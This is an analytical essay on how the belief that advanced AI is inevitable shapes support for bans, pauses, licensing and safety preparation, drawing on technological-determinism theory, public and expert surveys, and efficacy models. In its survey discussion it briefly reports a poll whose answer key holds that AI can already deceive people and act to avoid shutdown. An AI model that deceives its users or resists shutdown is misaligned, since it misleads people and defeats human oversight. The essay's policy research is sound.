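# How belief that advanced AI is inevitable shapes regulatory and safety choices

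## What the belief claims and which policies it bears on

People who believe advanced AI is inevitable think someone will build it whatever governments, companies or the public choose. Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work. Some people who develop, regulate or write about AI hold versions of this belief, which matters for policy because it affects what they think rules can achieve. Someone who thinks no decision could prevent advanced AI has little reason to back a ban, but perhaps a strong reason to back safety research.

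Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, stated the belief in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He wrote that progress in the underlying technology was "inexorable, driven by forces too powerful to stop", but that people could still change the order in which developers build things, which applications they choose and how the technology reaches society.

That metaphor combines separate questions about whether advanced AI arrives, when it arrives, what form it takes, who builds it and what safeguards come with it. Being certain about one doesn't settle the others. Amodei thought that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027, while interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, might need five to ten years to become a reliable way of finding faults. To narrow that gap, he wanted tight controls on chip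 exports to China, so that democracies could use part of a one- or two-year lead to work on interpretability before moving on to the most powerful systems. His essay begins by calling progress unstoppable, but it treats the date, the builder and the safeguards as open to choice.

Expecting advanced AI is also a weaker position than thinking that nobody could prevent it. Someone might give an effective international ban an 8 percent chance of coming about, and think advanced AI has a 30 percent chance of arriving under such a ban and a 95 percent chance without one. Their overall forecast would be 0.08 × 0.30 + 0.92 × 0.95, or about 90 percent. A second person might put the chance at 90 percent with or without a ban. Both would give the same answer to a survey that asks only how likely advanced AI is, even though the first thinks a ban would cut the chance by about two-thirds.

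The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for an international halt, thinks advanced AI could arrive soon but is convinced that people can and should stop it. In MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), its researchers are unwilling to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They also expect a catastrophe if anyone builds it this decade. Whether AI *should* go ahead is a value judgement, separate from when it might arrive and whether people can stop it, but people who welcome the technology sometimes draw that judgement from a claim about what is possible.

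Conditional inevitability is the narrower belief that if one developer or country holds back, another will build advanced AI anyway. It is the premise of the race argument, and if enough developers act on it, they can help make it true. Amodei gives a version of it in his essay, where he writes that if the United States and China reach powerful AI together, geopolitical incentives will make any slowdown "essentially impossible". Someone can hold this belief and still think that both countries could stop if they agreed to, which the unqualified belief rules out.

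### Technological determinism

The theory behind the unqualified belief, technological determinism, is much older than AI. It holds that technology develops by its own logic and society must adapt to it. The economist Robert Heilbroner gave a classic but cautious modern statement of it in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He found two claims in Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you the feudal lord and the steam-mill the industrial capitalist. The first is that technologies appear in a fixed order, and the second is that a given technology imposes a particular pattern of social relations. Heilbroner offered three pieces of evidence for the fixed order: separate inventors often reach the same result at about the same time, technology seldom leaps ahead (nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500), and scientists can say in general terms what will be possible decades ahead. He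 attributed these patterns to limits on what people know and what they can make. Watt and Boulton, for example, understood steam but still struggled to fit a piston to a cylinder.

Heilbroner considered this only a plausible case, and it supports inevitability less than it seems to. Even if the steam-mill can only come after the hand-mill, it need not come at all. He confined the claim to societies that want to develop such technology, and he granted that public policy affects its direction. Interchangeable parts failed to catch on in France and England for lack of government interest or market demand, and succeeded in America largely because the government backed them. On the social effects of machines, he accepted only "soft determinism". He concluded that determinism is a problem of a particular era, when technology changes quickly and the agencies for controlling it are still rudimentary.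 If he was right, technology seems unstoppable partly because controls are weak, and stronger controls would make that impression less accurate.

The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in a chapter of Smith's collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), distinguished three senses of technological determinism. In normative accounts, technology looks autonomous because a society has let efficiency and productivity override its other standards. In accounts based on unintended consequences, nobody controls the outcome because nobody can foresee what an invention will do. In nomological accounts, the laws of nature and the present state of technology fix what comes next, whatever people want. Bimber thought only nomological accounts deserved the name. Much talk of unstoppable AI fits the normative account better, since it appeals to profit and national power, which people could, with difficulty,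 want less.

Sally Wyatt, a scholar of science and technology studies, distinguished four kinds of technological determinism in *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008). Descriptive determinism is the claim that technology develops apart from social forces and causes social change. Methodological determinism is a research approach in which the analyst starts from the tools a society has and works outwards. Normative determinism concerns technology that is no longer subject to political accountability. Justificatory determinism is the use of the idea to defend decisions, as when an employer explains layoffs by saying that no firm could have refused the new machines. This last kind makes statements about AI hard to interpret, because a minister or an executive may call a technology unstoppable to excuse a decision, whether or not they believe it. Dotson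 (2015) treats determinism as a mentality of government that favours adapting to technology over steering it democratically, and extends the point to Silicon Valley's ideal of "permissionless innovation".

In 2015 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, proposed that military and economic competition pushes unwilling societies to adopt new technology. He explained the steps in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. At first, most groups are free to ignore a new technology. Once one group adopts it and gains wealth or military strength, the others must adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Dafoe said that technology only opens the door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". The pressure is hard to see up close, because wars are rare and people mostly respond to threats they anticipate.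 Dafoe thinks this is why scholars who study single inventions tend to find human choice, while those who study centuries find something closer to determinism.

Statistical evidence supports part of the mechanism. *Technological Change and the International System* (2021) covers two hundred years of technology adoption and finds that countries adopt new technologies faster when the international system is less dominated by a few states. Government policies to promote adoption were also associated with concern about rising foreign competition. But the finding is about the speed of adoption and does not show that any given technology had to exist. Because the pressure to adopt varies with the balance of power, politics can presumably alter it.

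Dafoe's theory supports conditional inevitability much better than unqualified inevitability. In the same interview, he said that a globally coordinated humanity could limit AI deployment to what was safe. He makes a stronger determinist point about timing. The basic ideas behind neural networks existed long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful, and once it was, any doctoral student could experiment with them. A breakthrough therefore has a window, and Dafoe thinks it is unlikely to come much later. This weakens the case for a long pause on research, though less so if the pause also limits access to computing power.

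Scholars of the social shaping of technology object to determinism, citing detailed histories. Early makers of bicycles and aircraft had competing visions, and neither machine's form was settled in advance. Dafoe reports the same objection about AI, that speaking of artificial general intelligence as simply on its way deprives citizens of the chance to reimagine it. He answers that people who want to shape history need an accurate picture of where their efforts will have lasting effects. The two sides are partly discussing different things, since the critics focus on a technology's form and Dafoe on its arrival. Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, proposed the idea of technological momentum, which implies that whether people can stop a technology depends a good deal on when they try. Society shapes a young system fairly easily, but as money, skills and infrastructure gather around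 the system, it resists change and shapes society in turn, as the car did with American cities.

### Restraint and preparation

Restraint is any deliberate limit on building or deploying AI. These limits have quite different aims, so a version of the belief that would make one of them pointless may not undermine another.

The belief counts most against a ban, because a ban aims at prevention. If no choice could keep advanced AI from existing, a permanent ban or a permanent cap on capability would have drawbacks and no prospect of success. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, calls for this kind of ban on superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans. The phrase "While We Still Can" rests on a view close to Hughes's, that governments can do now what they may be unable to do later.

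A pause is a temporary halt to developing systems above some level of capability. It aims to delay advanced AI, which may be possible even if no one can prevent it for good. Someone certain that advanced AI will exist by 2060 may still think that a treaty would move its arrival from 2029 to 2036. A belief that the date is fixed would defeat the case for a pause. Conditional inevitability counts heavily against a halt by one company or country, but much less against one that all the leading developers join. The value of even a successful pause depends on what people do with the time. Amodei argued that a year or two could matter a lot, because by April 2025 researchers could trace a model's thoughts, which they could not do a year earlier. Dafoe's main historical case is also one of long delay rather than permanent prevention. Tokugawa Japan gave up firearms, and the choice held for roughly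 two centuries, until American warships arrived.

Licensing requires a developer to get official approval before training or releasing a model. A regulator could approve every application and still change which safeguards the models have, so the case for licensing can hold even if the arrival of advanced AI, and even its date, is certain. That case weakens if developers can move abroad or customers can buy an unlicensed equivalent there. This is another instance of conditional inevitability. A regulator that withholds approval for years has in effect imposed a pause, and the objections to a pause apply.

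People who think AI is unstoppable can still support some forms of restraint. Amodei, for example, wanted chip controls, which would restrain a rival. People also object to rules for reasons other than inevitability. Amodei opposed a law making companies scan their models at that stage because the science was too young for anyone to know what it should require. He favoured making companies disclose their safety practices instead.

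Preparation means measures that reduce harm from advanced AI once it exists, without trying to prevent or delay it. Examples include plans for AI-related emergencies, defences against misuse and support for displaced workers. People who are certain that advanced AI will arrive have a reason to prepare for it. Determinism about safeguards, the view that we will get the same protections whatever anyone does early, would undercut that reason. Dafoe takes a mild form of this view seriously. Safety-minded researchers helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, but developers needed something like it to make a saleable product. He suggests that without those researchers it might have come perhaps two years later. He still thinks safety work is a very good bet, and would aim it at problems that the market will not solve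 in time. MIRI's researchers doubt the value of preparation for a different reason. They expect catastrophe from smarter-than-human AI built this decade, so they see preparing for its arrival as a poor substitute for stopping it.

### What would show that the belief changes choices

The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Allen hold that influential people's belief in determinism has real consequences. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* takes up this remark in a discussion of AI. Hecht and Allen's claim is causal, and each available kind of evidence can settle only part of it.

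Suppose a survey finds that people who call advanced AI inevitable are less likely to support a pause. The belief may have lowered their support. Or people who dislike regulation may use inevitability as a convenient argument, which would be Wyatt's justificatory determinism across a population. Distrust of government may also produce both attitudes. The correlation would still show how often the two attitudes occur together, and so whether there is a pattern to explain.

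A randomized experiment rules out those rival explanations because it assigns people at random to read either that AI is unstoppable or something else. It measures the effect of a text on answers given shortly afterwards. If the text also makes AI sound more powerful or more frightening, the effect may come from that, so a careful experimenter also checks whether the text changed the belief itself. The results may also not apply to legislators deciding on a bill, since the participants are volunteers filling in a questionnaire.

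The evidence about legislators and executives comes mostly from documents such as speeches, memos, votes and company policies. These can show that a decision-maker gave inevitability as a reason at a particular moment, but they rarely show that the person would have chosen differently without that belief. The case that the belief affected the decision is stronger when private papers match the public reasons, or when someone changes their mind about inevitability and then changes policy while their other incentives stay much the same.

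If the belief does lower support for restraint, that is an error only where the belief is false or overstated. A voter who correctly judges that a ban cannot work is right to count this against the ban. People can overstate the belief by misjudging the odds, such as by giving a treaty a one in a hundred chance of working when it has one in five. With stakes like those MIRI describes, a one in five chance might justify a great deal of expense. Even people who are right that the technology will arrive can overstate the belief by moving from "nobody can prevent this for ever" to "nobody can delay it" or "nobody can affect how safe it is".

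## Who expects advanced AI to arrive regardless, and what they want done

Most American adults expect advanced AI to arrive, and most also want to slow it down. The fullest evidence is in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Seventy-five percent of respondents thought someone would develop AI equal to human experts, and 15 percent thought something would prevent it. For AI well beyond human ability, the figures were 67 and 23 percent. Yet 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64 percent supported an immediate pause until someone proves the technology safe.

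### What the pollsters asked

Respondents first read descriptions of two kinds of system. Expert-level AI meant systems that work towards complicated goals on their own and match human experts at many kinds of work, such as running a research project from start to finish. Superhuman AI meant systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks. The descriptions mentioned a controversy over whether to build these systems. They also named large companies that were already trying to build them, which may have made success seem more likely.

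The pollsters then asked "When do you think the following will be developed?", with options from "already exists" to "never". Forty-nine percent expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. Very few chose "never". The 75 and 67 percent came from a separate question about how development would go. About half of respondents expected companies to build advanced AI quickly and with minimal safeguards. Bryson Gillette's "prevent" category covers both technical obstacles and government action, so it groups people who think scientists will get stuck with people who think governments will impose a ban.

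The firm's summary refers to the "perceived inevitability of development", which overstates the answers. The 75 percent includes an unknown mix of people who think a ban could prevent advanced AI and people who think nothing could.

The survey's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, had an interest in the results. It published the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on advanced AI development. It released the survey on 19 October 2025, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence came out that week. The institute's own account, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), emphasises that only 5 percent of adults support the status quo of fast, unregulated development. Those 5 percent wanted companies to develop AI "as quickly as possible". Bryson Gillette counted 17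 percent as content with the development of expert-level AI, because it included people who would leave the matter to normal business processes.

Sixty-four percent of adults found a pause acceptable, but fewer may prefer it to the alternatives. Respondents rated each approach separately, so they could support several at once, including approaches that conflict. Among the people who knew least about AI, a pause was the second most popular approach, but 39 percent also supported unrestricted development. Some of them probably agree with most things a pollster proposes.

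### Knowledge, expectation and caution

Bryson Gillette tested respondents on 16 things that AI can or cannot yet do, and sorted the respondents by score into high (24 percent), moderate (61 percent) and low (15 percent) groups. The high scorers were the most likely to expect advanced AI. They were also the most likely to think that companies should never develop it, or should do so only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe.

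| Knowledge score | Expect expert-level AI | Want it held back | Expect superhuman AI | Want it held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 86% | 71% | 77% | 72% |
| Moderate | 74% | 58% | 66% | 64% |
| Low | 59% | 45% | 54% | 49% |

If expecting AI usually made people give up on restraint, the columns would more likely move in opposite directions. But the groups also differ in age and education. Nearly half of the high scorers were 55 or older and 53 percent had been to college, and both older and college-educated adults were more likely to expect advanced AI. The test itself may also produce some of the pattern. Two of the correct answers were that AI can already deceive people and can already act to avoid being shut down. People who believe those things score higher and also have a reason to worry.

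The pattern differs when people rate their own knowledge. Among those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 59 percent expected superhuman AI, compared with 70 percent of those who claimed a basic understanding. The self-described experts were also unusually relaxed about the technology, and 46 percent supported unrestricted development. As with the test scores, lower expectations went with less caution, but here the people who claimed the most knowledge showed both.

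The pattern for a pause is less clear. High scorers favoured rules like those for pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release, and a pause was not among their top three approaches. It was in the top three for women, people without a college degree, households earning under $50,000, low scorers and people who said they knew nothing about AI. All five groups were less likely than the average adult to expect either kind of AI, though for women the difference was only one point. This might mean that people support a pause less when they think AI is coming, but the rankings show only which approaches each group likes best. If high scorers like every kind of regulation more, a pause could rank fourth among them and still have more support than it has among low scorers.

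### How much the two majorities overlap

Out of every 100 adults, 67 expect superhuman AI and 64 back a pause. Those figures add up to 131, so at least 31 people must be in both groups. Support for a pause among those who expect superhuman AI is therefore between 46 percent (31 of 67) and 96 percent (64 of 67).

The same calculation for expert-level AI gives a higher minimum. Seventy-five percent expect it and 64 percent back a pause. These add up to 139 percent, so at least 39 percent must do both, which is a bare majority (52 percent) of those who expect it. If both totals were too high by the survey's full 2.2-point margin of error, that minimum would drop from 52 to about 48 percent.

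The high scorers provide the strongest case. Eighty-six percent of them expected expert-level AI and 71 percent wanted it held back, so at least 57 percent held both views. This means at least about two-thirds of the well-informed people who expected expert-level AI thought companies should not build it under present conditions.

These minimums show that expecting advanced AI does not generally end support for restraint, though it may reduce that support. Each row below is consistent with 67 percent of adults expecting superhuman AI and 64 percent supporting a pause.

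| Support for a pause among those who expect superhuman AI | Support among everyone else |
|---|---|
| 46% | 100% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 68% | 56% |
| 96% | 0% |

The first and last rows are the mathematical limits, which nobody would expect to find in real data. The middle two are both plausible, but in one, people who expect superhuman AI are 12 points less likely than others to back a pause, and in the other they are 12 points more likely. Telling which is right requires knowing how the same individuals answered both questions. Bryson Gillette published breakdowns by party, sex, age, income, education and familiarity with AI, but not by whether respondents expect superhuman AI.

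An older survey could fill part of the gap. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports three waves of a survey of US adults. In the mid-2023 wave, 1,099 people forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence would arrive, with "never" as an option, and gave their views on policy. Sixty-three percent supported a ban on smarter-than-human AGI, and 71 percent supported regulation that slows AI development. The data and code have been released, so an analyst could use the individual answers to check whether people who expect superintelligence within five years are more or less likely to support a ban than those who think it is distant or will never come.

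The policy answers would need little work, because *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) already combines similar items into two scales, one for slowing AI down and one for banning its most advanced forms. The first scale includes a reversed item, "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development", which helps correct for people who agree with every statement.

The forecasts are harder to interpret. Among respondents who didn't answer "never", the median forecast was two years for AGI but five for human-level AI. Many specialists use the two terms to mean much the same thing, so a good number of respondents were probably guessing at what AGI meant. Even clear forecasts would not show whether respondents think AI is inevitable, because they might expect it soon while thinking that governments could stop it.

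### Polls on pace and pauses

Other pollsters, with other sponsors, also find large majorities for caution. In February 2026, 63 percent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent thought the pace was about right and 2 percent thought it was too slow, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In an Economist/YouGov poll that May, 71 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

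When Anthis and colleagues asked a similar question in 2023, only 49 percent thought the pace too fast. Concern has probably grown since then, although differences in wording and sampling could explain some of the change. In a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected.

Polls find similar support for a pause even when they propose different terms. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, a survey of 1,509 adults in July and August 2025, asked about a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, lasting until stronger regulations were in place. Sixty-seven percent favoured it, 16 percent opposed it and 17 percent were not sure. The Future of Life Institute survey found 64 percent support for a pause until someone proved the technology safe, and in 2023 Anthis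 and colleagues found 69 percent support for a six-month pause. Such similar results suggest that people were approving of caution in general and paying less attention to the terms.

One-sided wording might have inflated these figures. Verasight began its question by telling people that "some experts have proposed" a pause, and gave no argument against one. Anthis and colleagues tested for this by also asking the question from the critics' point of view, and support fell only from 69 to 66 percent.

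None of these questions measures whether people think AI can be stopped. A person who thinks AI is moving too fast may believe that governments could slow it, or may regard it as beyond control. Polls on the ethics of AI have the same gap. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 adults conducted in October 2025. Thirty-six percent agreed that, given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create AI, and about 27 percent agreed that creating it is wrong whatever the benefits. Both statements concern what people should do, and either group could include people who think the outcome is already settled.

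Live Science headlined its article on a reader poll, *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*, with the claim that readers believe it is too late to stop AI. But of the more than 1,700 people who chose to take part, 46 percent wanted to stop AI development now. Another 30 percent wanted to slow it until there were adequate safeguards, according to Techno-Science's *Will AI surpass us?*, and the idea that it was too late came from the comments. The participants were self-selected and do not represent the public, but the episode shows how easily people confuse wanting to stop AI with thinking it can be stopped.

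A better poll would ask people how likely advanced AI is if the major governments agree to ban it, and how likely it is if they do not. Only those who gave the same high probability both times would believe that advanced AI is inevitable.

### What researchers think

AI researchers are much less keen on a halt than the public is. In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 70 percent of the 475 participants opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Two-thirds of the participants were academics. The survey accompanied a panel report the society published in 2025.

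This should not be put down to a belief that AGI is unstoppable, because 76 percent thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and people who think a danger is remote have little reason to stop work over it. Many also favoured other kinds of control. Eighty-two percent thought the public should control any AGI that private companies develop. In the part of the survey on ethics and safety, 61 percent chose regulation as a key strategy. Participants could choose which parts to answer, and only 31 percent answered the one on robots and other embodied AI, so some of these percentages may come from far fewer than 475 people.

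RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes the majority as people who either do not support a halt or believe that nobody could enforce one. The 70 percent figure therefore combines researchers who want the work to continue with researchers who would welcome an enforceable halt but doubt that one could exist. The panel saw that this doubt might matter. In its chapter on ethics and safety, AAAI (2025) warned in passing that "the idea of inevitability may prevent any effective response", but it offered no evidence that this happens.

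The largest survey of researchers' forecasts has another limitation, because it leaves out the possibility of a successful ban. Korzekwa and others at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the group's 2022 survey. But the researchers had to assume that science would continue without disruption, which rules out a successful ban.

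*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey in which 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults answered the same questions about AI that can feel and perceive. The median respondent in each group gave such AI a 50 percent chance of existing by 2050, and the groups' forecasts did not differ significantly overall. Their policy views differed widely. Forty-one percent of the public and 17 percent of researchers thought developers should never choose to build such systems. Forty-one percent of the public and 66 percent of researchers opposed government bans.

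The two groups expected this kind of AI at about the same time, so the expected date cannot explain much of their disagreement. Their views on whether it will ever exist may still play some part, since researchers gave a median chance of 10 percent that it never would, and the public gave 25 percent. The topic is also narrower than advanced AI, and answers vary a good deal with the wording. Only 31 percent of the public backed government bans in this survey, but at least 61 percent supported a ban on developing sentience in AI when Anthis and colleagues asked in 2023.

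*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They agreed that AI might repeatedly improve itself but disagreed about when, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Almost all favoured measures to increase transparency, but they were split over whether regulators should set "red lines". Transparency rules can be worth having even if nobody can stop the technology, so people who disagree about whether it can be stopped could still agree on them. The interviewees may have had other reasons, and 25 people are too few to show how common any view is.

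### What officials think

Evidence about people in government comes mainly from local officials. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected local officials in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and another 504 in 2023, after the release. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. It rose most among Republicans, from 43 to 68 percent, and rose from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats.

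Officials also became more pessimistic, and the share who expected AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2023. Support for regulation therefore grew during a year of rapid, visible progress in AI. This is weak evidence against the idea that visible progress makes officials give up on rules. Hatz and colleagues surveyed different people in the two years and could not rule out other influences during that time. They also did not ask whether officials had come to see AI as harder to stop.

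In an experiment within the survey, Hatz and colleagues randomly chose some officials to read a short prompt pointing out that children born in their community today might still be alive in 2100. Everyone then rated AI's likely effect on the United States up to that year, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). Officials who had read the prompt gave ratings 0.12 points higher on average (p = 0.127; 95 percent confidence interval −0.03 to 0.27), so the prompt may have had no effect or a modest positive one. The prompt encouraged officials to think about the distant future and had nothing to do with whether AI is inevitable, so experiments on messages about AI itself are a better guide to the effects of that belief.

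Officials considered policies such as retraining for workers who lose their jobs to automation, which 76 percent supported, and rules to make sure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, which 72 percent supported. Retraining is preparation and the rules limit how organisations use AI, so an official could support both while being certain that advanced AI is coming. The policy questions had little to do with preventing it. Many officials were also not confident in their answers. Over half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57 percent thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years.

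There is even less data on national policymakers. Hatz and colleagues knew of only one earlier survey of American policymakers' opinions on AI, in which Horowitz and Kahn asked 690 officials about uses such as self-driving vehicles and automated surgery. Both surveys covered local officials, not the members of Congress and federal regulators who would have to approve a national pause or run a licensing system. Researchers have to infer what those federal officials believe about inevitability from their speeches, bills and votes.

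## Why people may not back a policy they think cannot work

A person can fear advanced AI and want it stopped but still decline to back a ban because they expect the ban to fail. This is one way the belief that advanced AI is inevitable could weaken support for restraint. It depends on perceived efficacy, which is how likely a person thinks an action or policy is to achieve its aim.

A person backs a policy when its expected benefit, meaning the benefit if it works times the chance they give it of working, is greater than its drawbacks. If someone rates the benefit of a successful ban on advanced AI at 100 and the ban's drawbacks at 20, they need to give it more than a 20% chance of working. At 40%, the expected benefit is 40, so they back the ban. If they then come to think that someone will build advanced AI anyway, and lower the chance to 10%, the expected benefit falls to 10. They should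 now oppose the ban, even though they fear AI as much as before.

The same fall in p would reverse the choice only for people whose threshold, C divided by B, lies between 0.1 and 0.4. Someone who expects a catastrophe might put B at 2,000 and would back a ban with more than a 1 percent chance of working, while someone who thinks AI is mostly harmless might put B at 30 and would have opposed the ban even when p was 0.4. Belief that advanced AI is inevitable should therefore most affect the choices of people who are moderately worried.

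Because the formula multiplies p by B, warnings about AI's dangers should also have less effect on people who think nothing can stop it. Raising B from 100 to 150 adds 20 to the expected benefit when p is 0.4, but only 5 when p is 0.1. In *Why and How*, Athias (2026) builds a formal model on a similar idea. Citizens in the model judge a public norm on both its merit and its feasibility, and arguments persuade them best when they cover both. Athias tests the model on Swiss attitudes to giving foreigners the same opportunities as citizens. Moving from a private to a public job, which brings more contact with officials who know how rules work in practice, raised support for equal treatment by 10 percentage points. But Athias does not observe the arguments people heard, and a new job could change their views in other ways.

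### Adoption and effectiveness

A policy's chance of success is the chance that governments adopt it multiplied by the chance that it then achieves its aim. If a treaty has a 50 percent chance of adoption and an 80 percent chance of working once adopted, its chance of success is 40 percent. That falls to 10 percent if the chance of working once adopted drops to 20 percent, or if the chance of adoption drops to 12.5 percent.

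Unqualified inevitability belief makes a policy seem less likely to work, since it implies that a ban would fail even if every legislature passed it. Conditional inevitability belief has the same effect on a rule that binds only one company or country. People who expect rivals to refuse to sign a treaty will think its adoption less likely, while those who expect rivals to sign and cheat will think it less likely to work. Someone who thinks AI companies have too much influence over politicians doubts only that a ban would pass, and may believe it would work well if it did.

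In the formula above, C is a cost that people bear whether or not governments adopt the policy. In practice, most costs come only with adoption, since a ban that Congress never passes costs the economy nothing. A low chance of adoption is therefore no reason to oppose a policy. A person should favour it whenever w × B is greater than C, where w is the chance that it works once adopted.

### Why action should fall further than stated support

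Campaigners give up time and money even if the policy never passes. Campaigning is worthwhile only if the increase in the chance of adoption, multiplied by the policy's net value (w × B − C), is greater than the value of that time and money.

Suppose a campaigner could raise the chance of a policy's adoption by one percentage point, at a personal cost of 0.5. If the policy's benefit when it works (B) is 100, its cost (C) is 20, and the campaigner believes it has a 0.8 chance of working (w), its net value is 60. The campaign's expected gain is then 0.6, which exceeds the personal cost. If w falls to 0.4, the net value falls to 20 and the expected gain to 0.2, so the campaigner does not campaign. They would still tell a pollster that they support the policy, as long as w stayed above 0.2. If they came to think that Congress never listens, they would stop campaigning without changing their opinion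 of the policy.

Answering a poll takes little effort and has almost no effect on what happens, so respondents may say what they would like without considering whether it could work. Believing that advanced AI is inevitable should therefore reduce voting, donating, protesting and lawmakers' effort more than it reduces support in polls.

Lawmakers are probably more likely than voters to weigh a policy's chance of success before backing it. A senator has limited time and political capital, and can noticeably change a bill's chances. A single vote almost never decides an election, so people who vote or march presumably have other reasons, such as duty or solidarity, and may keep acting on them after they stop expecting to succeed.

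### Evidence from other policies

Randomized experiments show that evidence about whether a policy works changes people's stated support for it, but only slightly. Reynolds, Stautz and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, pooled studies that compared people who read such evidence with people who did not. Evidence that a policy fails reduced support by 0.14 standard deviations, equivalent to a fall from 50 to 44 percent (10 studies, 5,078 people). Evidence that a policy works raised support by 0.11 standard deviations, equivalent to a rise from 50 to 54 percent (35 studies, 30,858 people).

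Most of these studies had a high risk of bias. Reynolds and colleagues also included messages about a policy's harms, which may have lowered support without making people doubt that the policy would work. Believing that advanced AI is inevitable could have a larger effect than these messages did, because it gives people reason to doubt every policy meant to prevent advanced AI, whereas learning that one tax fails leaves them free to support another.

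Climate change is a closer comparison, because some people think it is unstoppable. Mayer and Smith (2019), in *Unstoppable climate change?*, analysed two cross-national surveys covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People who thought climate change was unstoppable were less likely to have changed their behaviour or to be willing to pay to address it. The belief also changed the relationship between how dangerous people thought climate change was and how they responded, as one would expect if people multiply p by B.

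These results may not carry over to AI policy. Many climate studies measure personal behaviour, such as saving energy at home, which people can do without having a view on whether any law would work. Cutting one's own emissions also reduces the total a little, whereas giving up a chatbot does almost nothing to stop a company from training a more powerful model. The causation may also run the other way, because people who do not want to change their habits have a motive to decide that the problem cannot be solved.

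In climate surveys of Americans who accept that the climate is warming, those who doubt that other people will do enough tend to support climate policy more, while those who think humans can do nothing tend to support it less. This fits the distinction between adoption and effectiveness, since someone can expect governments to neglect a policy and still think it would work. This fatalism about what humans can do is about as strongly linked to lower policy support as it is to weaker intentions to sign petitions or write to officials. If it mainly reduced action, its link with intentions should be clearly stronger, although stating an intention also takes no effort.

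An experiment with real donations gives better evidence of how people act. For *The narrative of policy change*, Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023) recruited about 6,000 Americans who thought humans were causing climate change but did not know that the government had made substantial progress on it in 2022. Some watched a video about the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in US history, which Congress had passed that August. The video only slightly raised their belief that government responds to citizens (by 0.07 standard deviations) and had no effect on their climate activism.

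Others watched the same video followed by a five-minute animated story about a woman who helps build a climate march after her dog dies in a heatwave. The story raised belief in government responsiveness by a further 0.5 standard deviations. It also increased donations to climate lobbying groups by 19 percent and made people 54 percent more likely to look for information about nearby marches, but had no detectable effect on emails to Congress. The effects lasted into a second survey one to four days later, which participants did not know was connected to the first.

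This is fairly good evidence that people do more when they think campaigning can change policy. It bears less directly on the belief that advanced AI is inevitable, because the story was about whether citizens can get a law passed, while that belief is mostly about whether the law would work. The story also made viewers feel more hopeful and motivated, and Page and colleagues found signs that both these emotions and the change in belief about campaigning contributed to the increase in action. They did not test whether a discouraging story would reduce action by a similar amount.

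In the same paper, 28 percent of registered voters said they would be willing to contact officials about climate change, but only 8 percent said they had done so in the previous year. In a separate survey of 500 young adults, the most common reason given for never having pushed for a policy change was that it would make no difference. Some respondents may have believed this, but others may have used it as an excuse for never getting round to it.

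One result counts against the prediction that action falls further than stated support. *Fear motivates and dread stalls* reports a study that measured ten emotions about 420 people felt at the time. Support for climate policy was lower among people who felt more dread and higher among those who felt more fear. The prediction implies that dread should be linked more clearly to performance on a task measuring climate action than to policy support, but the ten emotions together did not significantly predict performance. The estimate for dread was negative but not statistically significant (p = 0.107). Helplessness, the emotion closest to a sense of futility, predicted neither policy support nor performance. However, the study measured passing moods, and a settled belief that a policy cannot work might have a different effect.

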